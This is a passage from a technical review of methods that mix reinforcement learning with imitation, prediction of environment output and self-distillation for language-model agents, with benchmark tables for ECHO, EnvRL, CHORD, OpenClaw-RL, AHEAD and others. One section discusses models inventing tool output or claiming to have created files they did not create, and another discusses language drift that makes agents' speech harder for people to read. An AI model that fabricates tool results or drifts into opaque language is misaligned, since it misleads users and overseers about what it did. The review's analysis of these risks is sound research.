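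The format warnings, which the model soon memorised, show an extreme form of the same effect. Their loss fell from about 5.6 to below 0.05 per token, while the loss on ordinary output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to details that no model could know in advance, such as file names and byte counts, but also say it still provides a useful gradient. These claims can't both be entirely true, because if no model could predict the remaining details any better, their gradient would average out to zero and add only noise. The gradient stays useful only while the model keeps encountering new situations whose results it can still learn to predict.

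### What ECHO gained

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models on 8,770 terminal tasks, with and without the prediction loss. One was a Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by the model GLM-4.6. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for GRPO and then for ECHO. The first column covers 100 tasks held back from the training collection, and the second covers a public set of 100 harder tasks.

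| Starting model | Held-out tasks | OpenThoughts-TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 → 63.7 | 9.5 → 11.4 | 2.70 → 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5 → 73.1 | 11.6 → 12.9 | 7.64 → 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 → 65.0 | 9.8 → 15.1 | 5.17 → 10.79 |

On TerminalBench-2.0, each model made 445 attempts, five at each of the 89 tasks. Qwen3-8B's successes roughly doubled from 12 to 23, and Qwen3-14B's from 23 to 48. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be. The model with demonstrations barely changed, going from 34 successes to 35.

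On the held-out tasks, the model trained on demonstrations gained 9.6 points, slightly more than the model without them. This is evidence against the idea that demonstrations had already taught it how a terminal behaves. Some of what ECHO taught may not have carried over to TerminalBench-2.0, which used a different program to connect the model to the terminal.

ECHO provided most of the benefit of demonstrations on the easier tests. Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO and no demonstrations solved 63.7 per cent of the held-out tasks, against 63.5 for the model trained on demonstrations and then with GRPO. The figures were 11.4 and 11.6 on OpenThoughts-TBLite, and 5.17 and 7.64 on TerminalBench-2.0, where ECHO closed half of the gap between plain GRPO and GRPO with demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.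 The terminal's output shows what a command did but not what an expert would have done instead.

Training also became faster for the smaller models. Qwen3-8B needed 240 steps to match the best overall score that GRPO reached at step 460. Qwen3-14B took 380 steps with either method, but went on to reach a higher score.

### Reducing the weight on a schedule

Instead of relying on the loss to fade, a program can reduce λ itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, start with a fairly high weight and lower it to zero along a cosine curve:

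$$\lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_0}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. The weight falls to 85 per cent of its starting value after a quarter of the training, 50 per cent halfway through and 15 per cent after three quarters. It applies to two losses. One trains the model to predict what it will observe after an action, and the other trains it to work out which action led from one observation to the next.

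Wang and colleagues tested the method, EnvRL, on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Constant weight of 0.2 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Linear decrease from 0.2 | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| Cosine decrease from 0.2 | 77.4 | 67.0 |

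They conclude that a permanent prediction loss eventually interferes with the main task. But the comparison changes the loss's average weight as well as its timing. A weight that falls from 0.2 to zero along either curve averages 0.1, half the constant weight. The published results don't include a run with a constant weight of 0.1, which would have separated the two effects.

In their test of different starting weights, the model scored 72.3 on ALFWorld and 57.8 on WebShop when the weight decreased from 0.4 on a cosine schedule, averaging 0.2. That is worse than a constant 0.2 and about the same as GRPO alone. This suggests that a schedule doesn't make up for a starting weight that is too high, and that part of the advantage of decay may come from giving prediction less weight overall. The difference between the cosine and linear schedules is too small to support a preference, since the cosine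 results had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop over three training runs.

A starting weight of 0.2 worked well for EnvRL, although a constant weight of 0.2 could make ECHO collapse. The two weights aren't directly comparable. EnvRL uses a separate pass to predict descriptions of rooms or products from the current observation and action, while ECHO predicts terminal output from the whole transcript.

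### The same weight on other models and tasks

*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ECHO on models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It uses λ = 0.02, following Shrivastava and colleagues, and reports no new search for the best value. The table gives the average percentage of exactly right answers, first for GRPO and then for ECHO. Multi-step questions require facts from more than one article.

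| Model | Single-step questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.3 → 44.6 | 17.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6 → 44.3 | 18.9 → 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9 → 49.8 | 29.4 → 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 → 50.6 | 32.4 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 48.8 | 35.8 → 38.2 |

ECHO sometimes does worse than GRPO, which is why Ran and colleagues call it unstable. The drops are small, though, and the largest comes mostly from a few questions. Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.2 points lower on multi-step questions, and 1.0 of those points comes from a 125-question test on which it got five fewer right.

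The table suggests that ECHO helps models with 3 billion parameters or more and slightly hurts smaller ones. This would fit Shrivastava and colleagues' suggestion that prediction and action compete for capacity in a small model. EnvRL, however, helped its smaller model more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a starting weight of 0.2 and gained 10.2 points on WebShop, while the 7-billion-parameter model did best with 0.1 and gained 2.5. Wang and colleagues reason that a larger model has already learned more about how such environments behave. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to the right weight.

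The choice of text that the model has to predict may matter more than the weight. Pages returned by a search engine contain many facts unrelated to the question, so Ran and colleagues keep only the sentences that most increase the probability of the model's actual next response. They also multiply the loss by $1-q$, where $q$ is the typical probability the model gave to the selected words. At $q=0.9$, the loss counts for a tenth of its full value.

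For Qwen3-1.7B, this combination reached 22.1 per cent on multi-step questions, compared with 17.7 for ECHO. Selection alone reached 21.7, and the confidence weight alone 20.3. Selection probably helps more because $1-q$ is high both for useful facts and for unpredictable but irrelevant ones. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also selects which observations to predict, and adjusts the balance of the losses according to the reward.

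Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested ECHO in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 90.5 to 94.5 per cent on ALFWorld and from 64.5 to 71.5 per cent on WebShop. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, the success rate rose from 64.5 to 67.5 per cent, but the average score fell from 52.8 to 44.8, probably because the model scored lower on the experiments it failed.

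Yu and colleagues instead train their model to predict its own next three actions at each point in a successful attempt, without predicting the observations in between. On ScienceWorld, every weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved on GRPO, a far wider range of working weights than Shrivastava and colleagues found for terminal output. Larger weights mainly sped up early learning. The range may be wider because the targets are short and consist of actions the model should take anyway, which leaves less room for conflict.

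In their method, the balance can also shift by accident. Only successful attempts count towards the prediction loss, and these become more common as the model improves. If the program simply adds up their losses, the prediction gradient grows with the number of successes. Yu and colleagues found that this caused sudden jumps in the size of the gradient late in training. Dividing the summed loss by the number of successes in each group reduced the jumps.

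### Does predicting a tool's output teach a model to invent it?

A model that has learned to predict what a tool returns might write the result itself instead of calling the tool. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that training on tool output teaches a model "to hallucinate the environment". For example, a model that fills in web forms might invent a field value or a confirmation page. The training loss would keep falling, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

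Verma's rule is to compute the loss only on words the model produced. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to check images with tools, follows the same rule so that the model learns to write code and answers rather than to predict the tool's response. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that the model might otherwise memorise rows from the training databases, and that a policy gradient on the database's words would give the model credit or blame for words it didn't choose.

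ECHO deliberately breaks this rule. In *ECHO Terminal Agents Learn World Models for Free*, Papailiopoulos and Shrivastava describe the whole change as no longer masking the terminal's output. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) supports the approach and argues that a model should have some idea of how its actions will affect its environment before it acts.

The objection about credit doesn't apply to ECHO, because its policy gradient still covers only the model's own words.

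Verma's warning is harder to judge because it concerns supervised training on another model's transcripts, and Verma does not measure how often invention occurs. Verma notes that tool output and other text from the environment can make up 90 per cent of such transcripts. If every token counts equally, nine tenths of the loss can come from words that the model should not write. ECHO gives such text much less weight. It averages the loss on the terminal's output separately and multiplies it by 0.05 or less, while the reward continues to favour commands that work.

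The success rates are evidence against models widely inventing results. The tests check what the model did in the terminal, so a model that only claims to have created a file will fail. The program also runs each command and returns the real output. A model could still skip a check because it predicts the result with confidence, and on TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO did reduce the average number of turns, from 24.3 to 19.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.3 to 37.7 for the version with demonstrations. But neither model became less successful, so if they skipped checks, those checks can't have mattered much on average. Qwen3-14B, which gained the most, took slightly more turns than before.

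Memorisation is a more realistic concern, and it isn't limited to the format warnings. ECHO improved predictions much more on tasks from the training collection than on unfamiliar ones such as OpenThoughts-TBLite, where Qwen3-8B's loss fell only from 0.35 to 0.25. Some of what the model learned must therefore be specific to the kind of task it trained on. That does little harm if the model only needs to know what an error message looks like, but a memorised database row may be out of date.

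None of these experiments tests directly for invented output. One direct test would be to change the contents of a file that the model has often seen in training, ask a question about it, and check whether the model opens the file and answers from the new version.

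## Is it better to train on both signals at once or in turn?

The coefficient λ sets how much each loss counts within an update. Training can also change the balance from one update to the next, or use only one signal at a time. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these choices with the mixture that *GAC* also uses, $(1-\mu)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}$.

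With a constant $\mu$ between 0 and 1, this is a joint objective. If $\mu$ is 1 for the first part of training and 0 for the rest, the learner imitates first and learns from reward afterwards, which is the usual order for language models. If $\mu$ switches back and forth between 1 and 0, the two kinds of update alternate. If $\mu$ falls slowly, training shifts from imitation to reward.

Alternating rapidly between the two signals, as in Weston's combined method, is almost the same as training on a weighted sum of their losses. Four small reward updates for each imitation update correspond roughly to a λ of 0.25. The schedule matters more when a stage lasts long enough for the learner to forget what the other stage taught, or when the learner can't use one signal until it has learned from the other.

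### A gradual shift from copying to writing

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gradually shifted from cross-entropy to reward when training networks to write headlines, translations and image captions. In their method, MIXER, the network first learns to predict human-written sentences using cross-entropy. It then writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself and gets a reward for how closely the result matches the human version, while cross-entropy still covers the earlier words. The part trained by reward grows in steps, for example from three words to six to nine in a 15-word caption, until it covers the whole sentence.

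Compared with training on cross-entropy alone, MIXER raised the scores for overlap with human-written text from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captions. Training on reward alone never converged in a reasonable time.

Mixing the two losses from a random start, without the gradual schedule, didn't work either. The Baidu learner succeeds with a similar approach, but its game has 80 words, while these tasks have between about 7,000 and 23,000. Ranzato and colleagues estimate that an untrained network is effectively choosing among about 10,000 possible next words, and a trained one among about 50. The larger the vocabulary, the more the learner needs to imitate before it can learn from the reward.

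They report no scores for a plain switch from imitation to reward, so the benefit of making the shift gradual is unclear. The gradual shift also takes some tuning. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) describes MIXER as very sensitive to the form of its schedule, and replaces the mixture with a better estimate of the reward for each word.

### How reward can spoil a language

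Suppose one network describes a picture and another has to pick it out from several. Both get a reward if the choice is right. If the speaker starts calling cherries "banana" and the listener adapts, they get the same reward as for plain English, but nobody else can understand them. Once imitation has stopped, nothing corrects the speaker. Researchers call this language drift. The Baidu teacher mostly prevents it because its script punishes any unexpected wording, but a reward that depends only on solving a task is less strict.

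Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested how the order of training affects the result. In self-play, a speaker network and a listener network learn by playing a game together. In supervised training, they learn from examples in a target language. One of their two games uses objects with six properties and a made-up language of 60 words. The other uses photographs with English captions, and the listener has to pick the right photograph from ten. In the photograph game, an approximation lets the listener's error pass back through the speaker's words, so the networks, unlike the Baidu learner, don't use a policy gradient.

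Supervision before self-play worked better than the reverse. Networks that start self-play with random weights have trouble inventing a useful language, and the one they invent usually differs from the target. Even a useful invented language interferes with later supervision. In a simplified game with ten words, networks trained first through self-play and then on the correct meanings of a few words learned those meanings but kept their old ones for the other words. Several words then meant the same thing, and the networks could no longer solve the task. When supervision came first, self-play gave meanings to the words that the examples had left out.

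But in the photograph game, starting with supervision was not enough. Switching once from captions to self-play worked much worse than schedules that kept returning to the captions. The networks' grasp of English usually dropped after each round of self-play, then rose above its earlier level in the next supervised round. Lowe and colleagues therefore treat self-play as an additional constraint on the language, which has to work in the game as well as fit the captions.

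This is good evidence for continuing to imitate during reward training, though not for doing both in the same update. None of the schedules adds the two losses. In the closest one, each update is randomly either supervised or self-play. The schedules that start with supervision gave similar results, except for the one with a single switch. All the schedules had the same number of captions, but each trained until it stopped improving, so the amount of computation could differ.

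Other ways to limit drift include freezing the speaker during self-play, which helped slightly in the photograph game, and using GRPO to penalise a language model for moving away from a reference copy. Predicting a teacher's replies is a less direct safeguard, because in a transformer it trains the words that follow the teacher's marker and protects the learner's own speech only through the shared weights. Success rates on puzzles or terminal tasks wouldn't show whether that speech had become harder to read.

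### Corrections first, ratings afterwards

Sometimes the order depends on how hard each signal is to collect. Liu, Tür and colleagues (*Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, 2018) trained a system that books cinema tickets. It has to work out the film, theatre, date, time and number of tickets, and choose what to do next. Correcting it after every turn takes an expert, but anyone can say at the end whether the booking succeeded. The researchers therefore trained it on corrections for a limited number of conversations, then on ratings.

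The system first trained on 100,000 recorded dialogues. On held-out dialogues of the same kind, it got all five details right 84.6 per cent of the time. When it held its own conversations with users who phrased things in new ways, the rate fell to 50.5 per cent. An early mistake can lead to a situation that never occurs in the recorded dialogues, and the system is then likely to make another mistake.

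In the next stage, an expert user corrected the details after each turn, and the system retrained on the old and new dialogues together. After 500 conversations, its accuracy was 67.5 per cent. The corrections were especially useful because they covered situations the system's own mistakes had led to. In the last stage, the system earned 15 points for a successful booking and lost one for every turn.

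Crowd workers then rated the system's turns from 1 to 5. The average was 3.99 after training on the recorded dialogues, 4.38 after 1,000 conversations with corrections, and 4.60 after the ratings stage. A system trained on ratings from the start still had a very low success rate after 10,000 conversations. A system trained on the recorded dialogues and then directly on ratings kept improving, but corrections raised the success rate faster.

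A simulator stood in for users throughout this training, and people only judged the results. The corrections were labels for the five details, so the system didn't have to learn from a teacher's sentences. The results support correcting a system before rewarding it, but they don't show that the two stages should be separate, because Liu and colleagues didn't try using corrections and ratings together.

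### Merging the two stages for language models

Most of the recent research on this question concerns language models that learn to solve math problems. As in *GAC*, the models imitate an expert's worked solutions, often written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, rather than learn to predict a teacher's replies.

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on both signals at once by adding the two losses and adjusting their weights according to the model's entropy $H$, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. The weight of the imitation loss is $0.5\,e^{-H}$, so it is 0.5 when the model is certain and falls to 0.18 at $H=1$. SRFT averaged 59.5 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 54.5 for imitation followed by reward. In an earlier comparison of separate stages, imitation followed by reward scored 52.5, while the reverse order scored 37.4, less than either stage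 alone.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, shift gradually by giving the model the beginning of a solution and letting it write the rest. The share they reveal starts at about 95 per cent and falls to 5 per cent over 300 training steps. For the last 200 steps the model gets no help. It earns a reward for the part it writes and has a small imitation loss on the part it was given. The results, in per cent, are averages over models trained on three kinds of problem:

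| Model | Reward alone | Imitation, then reward | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 |

A separate imitation stage helped the small model, which rarely found a right answer by itself, but hurt the larger one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the solutions. They also prove that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of a solution when the learner has only a reward, but grows only polynomially with hints. The proof compares UFT with reward alone, so it doesn't show that a gradual shift is better than imitating first.

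CHORD, from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, lowers $\mu$, the weight on the imitation loss, from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps. Constant values of $\mu$ did worse, sometimes worse than training on reward alone. A second version keeps $\mu$ constant but multiplies the imitation loss on each word by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. A word at $p=0.5$ gets a weight of 0.25 and one at $p=0.01$ gets about 0.01, so words very unlike the model's own style have little effect on training.

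The researchers compared both versions with a sequence whose imitation stage they had tuned by trying different learning rates and lengths:

| Test | Reward alone | Imitation, then reward | CHORD, falling μ | CHORD, word weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 13.2 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 8.5 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
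| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 45.8 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 56.2 |

The gains in mathematics are small, and the version with a falling $\mu$ lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro. The word weights seem more useful, because the version that uses them beat sequential training on all four tests.

### A stronger baseline

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that several papers had compared merged training against baselines whose imitation stage was faulty. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, threw away most of the gradient in some configurations. Another bug weighted examples of different lengths incorrectly. Fixing both raised the average score of a model trained only by imitation from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent. SRFT's baseline was instead weak because its learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers.

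They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B properly, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and compared them with merged methods. LUFFY mixes expert solutions into the model's own attempts, ReLIFT alternates between reward and imitation of solutions to hard problems, and HPT switches to imitation when all attempts at a problem fail. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
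|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then 500 reward steps | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation, then 50 reward steps | 55.6 | 59.2 | not tested |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

All the methods for Qwen used the same 46,000 problems and solutions. They didn't use equal computation, because the merged methods trained for 500 steps while the full sequence had an imitation stage and then 500 reward steps. But the version with 50 reward steps used 45 per cent less computation than LUFFY and 59 per cent less than ReLIFT, and still beat both in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues don't compare computation for SRFT or HPT, whose scores they took from the original papers.

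The gap is largest for Llama, which had seen less mathematics before this training. After the imitation stage, it began the reward stage solving about 60 per cent of the training problems. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never got above 30 per cent, so for much of their training most attempts received no reward. An imitation stage also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write any attempts.

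For mathematics, the best controlled evidence favours imitation first. The question remains open for other subjects, where SRFT kept a lead of 2.6 points. Limozin and colleagues didn't test UFT, CHORD, or a merged stage after a proper imitation stage. CHORD's setting was also different, with only 5,000 expert solutions and a model that already had its own way of answering. ECHO did something similar to a merged stage after imitation, using terminal output, and still helped a model that had already trained on demonstrations, at least on tasks like those in its training.

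Imitating first probably helps less when the learner imitates a teacher's replies than when it imitates correct solutions. Copying a correct solution immediately makes correct solutions more likely, which is what the reward stage needs. Predicting "No, the answer is kitchen" helps less directly. The replies also depend on what the learner says, so a separate first stage would train it only on comments about its early mistakes, not the ones it makes later.

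### Alternating reward with prediction

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, test a schedule for this kind of prediction. On WebShop and ALFWorld, their model trains on reward in every round. In every fourth round it makes an extra update to predict what the environment showed after each of its actions. It needs no new attempts for this, only the extra computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, without and then with the prediction updates. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps:

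| Model and reward method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 56.8 → 66.2 | 72.8 → 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 67.4 → 71.7 | 86.7 → 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 66.1 → 73.7 | 77.6 → 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 75.2 → 77.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 |

All eight results improved, although several gains are no larger than the reported variation. On WebShop with the smaller model and GRPO, every interval from 2 to 20 rounds beat training on reward alone, with success rates between 59.6 and 66.2 per cent.

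Li and colleagues didn't compare alternating the losses with adding them. EnvRL adds them, and a rough comparison is possible because its published baseline for the smaller model has exactly the same scores as theirs. With its cosine schedule, EnvRL finished within a point of TAPO on both tests. Its losses aren't identical to TAPO's, but there is no sign here that alternating is better or worse than adding.

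They did test whether prediction is useful only at the beginning. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 59.1 per cent with prediction in the first 20 rounds, 61.8 in the first 40 and 66.2 throughout. This favours continuing, but stopping early also means fewer prediction updates, with only ten in the first 40 rounds. Predicting every 20th round for the whole run reached 59.6, hardly more than stopping after 20 rounds, so the number of updates may matter more than their timing.

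The extra training on predicting shop pages may have slightly worsened the smaller model's mathematics, which neither the reward nor the prediction loss trained. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 59.1 per cent before training, 57.9 after GRPO and 56.5 after TAPO. The test has 1,319 problems, so the additional drop after TAPO is about 18 problems and could be chance.

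## Should the teacher's reply be predicted or turned into a correction?

A language model can often use a teacher's reply without any training. If its prompt includes "you should have checked the file first", it will probably check the file. On-policy distillation trains the model to check the file without that sentence in its prompt. This method uses the reply to correct the model's own words and doesn't train the model to produce the reply.

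Song and colleagues compared predicting a critique with learning from a revised answer, and each worked better on some tasks. On-policy distillation doesn't need a revised answer, because it corrects the original answer word by word.

### From a reply to new probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model to correct a date in a file. The model begins its answer with "Writing" and overwrites the file from memory, and the user objects that it should have checked the file first. The program then does the following:

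1. It keeps the model's answer as it is.
2. It adds the user's reply to the original request. Kleine Buening and colleagues label it as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. It runs the same model over the old answer with this longer prompt and records the probabilities of the possible words at each position.
4. It moves the model's probabilities without the reply towards the recorded ones.

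Papers on distillation use "teacher" to mean a copy of the learner whose longer prompt includes a hint. The method is "on-policy" because the model being trained generates the answer.

Suppose there are only three possible first words. In the table, $p$ is a word's probability without the hint and $q$ its probability with it:

| First word | $p$ | $q$ | $A=\log(q/p)$ | Change in the word's score |
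|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Writing" | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 | −0.60 |
| "Reading" | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +0.49 |
| "Which" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.11 |

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$:

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\approx 1.08$$

The last column shows which way training moves each score. Guo and colleagues derive this as $p(v)\,(A(v)-\bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average of $A$ weighted by $p$. "Reading" becomes more likely even though the model never wrote it.

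Kleine Buening's method uses only the log ratio of the word the model wrote, here −1.95 for "Writing". The average update over many sampled answers is the same as with the full comparison, but each individual update is noisier.

Both versions build on *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the method as SDPO and reports that stronger models benefit more. Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the model must be able to interpret the user's reply. Their results support this only partly. On AlpacaEval, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 gained 0.9 and 1.4 points, but Qwen3-4B gained more than the larger Qwen3-8B.

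### A score and a hint from the same message

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of correction with a reward. They train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. After each turn, a second model, the judge, reads what the assistant did and what came next, which may be a user message or a tool's output.

The judge scores the assistant's turn +1 if the task moves forward, such as when the user says thanks, −1 if the user asks for a change or a tool returns an error, and 0 if the result is unclear. If the message contains anything that would have improved the turn, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. A message like "Thanks, looks good" therefore gets a score of +1 but no hint.

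Each word $i$ of the assistant's answer then has the loss

$$\mathcal L_i=w_{\text{R}}\,\mathcal L_i^{\text{reward}}+w_{\text{D}}\,\mathcal L_i^{\text{distillation}},$$

with both weights set to 1. The first term comes from GRPO, but a user sees only one answer, so there is no group to compare it with. The score itself serves as the advantage of every word. The second term is zero when there is no hint.

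To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues apply the distillation loss only to the four words the model gives the highest probability at each position. They also clip each log ratio to between −1 and 1 and multiply it by the word's share of the probability. In the file example, this reduces the push against "Writing" from $0.7\cdot1.95\approx1.36$ to 0.7. Clipping matters because a hint can change some probabilities enormously. In one experiment with tools, a fifth of the answers reached the length limit by the end of training with clipping, compared with half without it.

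The judge writes three candidate hints. For each one, the program lists the four most likely words at every position with and without the hint, and counts the words that appear in both lists. It picks the hint with the highest total. This avoids hints that pull the model towards words it would hardly ever use. But on its own, the rule would favour a hint that changes nothing, because the two lists would be identical. The rule therefore works only if the judge has already rejected useless hints.

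### Three simulated users

In the experiments with OpenClaw, Qwen3-32B played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher in place of human users. All three worked on school mathematics problems. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!".

Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first response met a user's preference three times in a row without the user mentioning it first. The assistant was a 4-billion-parameter model, and the table gives averages over five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store information about the user and add it to the prompt instead of training the model.

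| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When the users shared a model, the combination needed about 27 per cent fewer sessions than the score alone and 65 per cent fewer than the hints alone. With separate models, it was no faster than the memory systems. Wang and colleagues say progress was slow with hints alone because only some messages contain a usable correction.

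The quality of the correction also matters. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter assistant, the combination needed 12.5 sessions with the selected hints and 16.1 with random ones, while the score alone needed 15.8, so random hints removed the whole advantage. Comparing only the word the assistant had written, rather than its four most likely words, raised the combination's average from 10.3 to 31.0 sessions, which is much slower than using the score alone. The extra noise of the one-word version can therefore slow learning when there are few conversations to learn from.

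The preferences in this test were fixed and simple enough for a program to check. Real users want less obvious things and may change their minds. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a change of preference, again with a simulated user. They trained Qwen3-4B for a user who wanted short, casual answers, and its answers beat those of the untrained model more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. When they reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adapted. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, so these results don't show how well the method would satisfy a person.

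### Giving the feedback only to the hinted copy

Sometimes a reply shows that an action failed but not what to do instead. In the household game ALFWorld, for example, an impossible command gets the response "Nothing happens". *AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a hint from a stronger model.

When an attempt fails, their program gives Claude Opus 4.7 the whole record. Claude marks the steps that were serious mistakes and writes a correction for each, such as "go to the dining table first to find the object." The hinted copy gets the game's response at every step and the correction at the marked steps. The model in training never learns to predict either.

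The comparison with the hinted copy also has no loss of its own. It only changes how strongly the reward acts on each word. If $A$ is the GRPO advantage of a failed attempt and $\delta$ the log ratio for a word, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda w\big],$$

where $w$ is $e^{-\delta}$, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the hint halves a word's probability, $e^{-\delta}$ is 2 and the limit reduces it to 1.2. At the starting value of $\lambda=0.5$, the word's penalty grows by 10 per cent. A word that the hint makes more likely gets a smaller penalty, but never a positive advantage. Unlike the distillation loss in OpenClaw-RL, this method can't directly encourage the action that the hint recommends.

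The table gives success rates on 128 ALFWorld tasks, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.1 | 75.0 | 81.2 |
| With the game's responses | 53.1 | 73.4 | 87.5 |
| With Claude's hints | 59.4 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| With both | 67.2 | 87.5 | 94.5 |

On the shopping test WebShop, using both raised the success rate of the three models by 26.5, 10.1 and 11.0 points over GRPO.

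These gains are surprisingly large for such a small intervention. The method changes a word's advantage by at most 10 per cent, only in failed attempts, and $\lambda$ falls to zero after 50 of the 150 training steps. Some of the difference may come from chance or from the baseline, since Jin and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper. When Claude could mark only one mistake per failed attempt, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 per cent on WebShop, almost 16 points below ordinary GRPO. Slightly different penalties seem unlikely to do that much damage, so separate training runs probably vary a lot.

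Other researchers' results also suggest caution about the baseline. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO alone brought Qwen2.5-7B above 90 per cent on ALFWorld, and ECHO's prediction loss, without hints from a stronger model, brought it to the same score as AHEAD, although the test tasks may have differed.

The hints still seem to help, since all three learners did better on ALFWorld with them than with the game's responses alone. Jin and colleagues also had three other models write the hints. The 3-billion-parameter learner scored between 81.2 and 89.1 per cent depending on which model wrote them, but the 1.7-billion-parameter learner always scored 67 or 68 per cent. They take this as a sign that a small model can't take advantage of better hints.

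### Predicting the feedback and learning from the correction

In SELF, the method that Guo and colleagues tested without a reward, the environment's response serves both purposes. It is the model's prediction target, and it also goes into the prompt of the hinted copy. The loss is

$$0.2\,\ell_{\text{prediction}}+1.0\,\ell_{\text{distillation}},$$

with each part averaged over its own words. The hinted copy's weights are a slowly updated average of the model's own, so what the model learns from prediction later improves the copy as well.

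The table shows what each part contributes for Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks for an online shop. A task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. Another language model judged whether each predicted response agreed with the real one.

| Training | Tasks solved by the model | Tasks solved by the hinted copy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | not reported | 32% |
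| Distillation only | 29.4% | 30.1% | not reported |
| Prediction only | 20.1% | not reported | 37% |
| Both | 38.7% | 46.7% | 73% |

To test the hinted copy, the program lets the model try an action, records the response and undoes the action. The copy then sees that response in its prompt before choosing an action. After training with distillation alone, seeing the response hardly helped, and the copy solved 0.7 percentage points more tasks than the model. When training also included prediction, the difference was 8 points.

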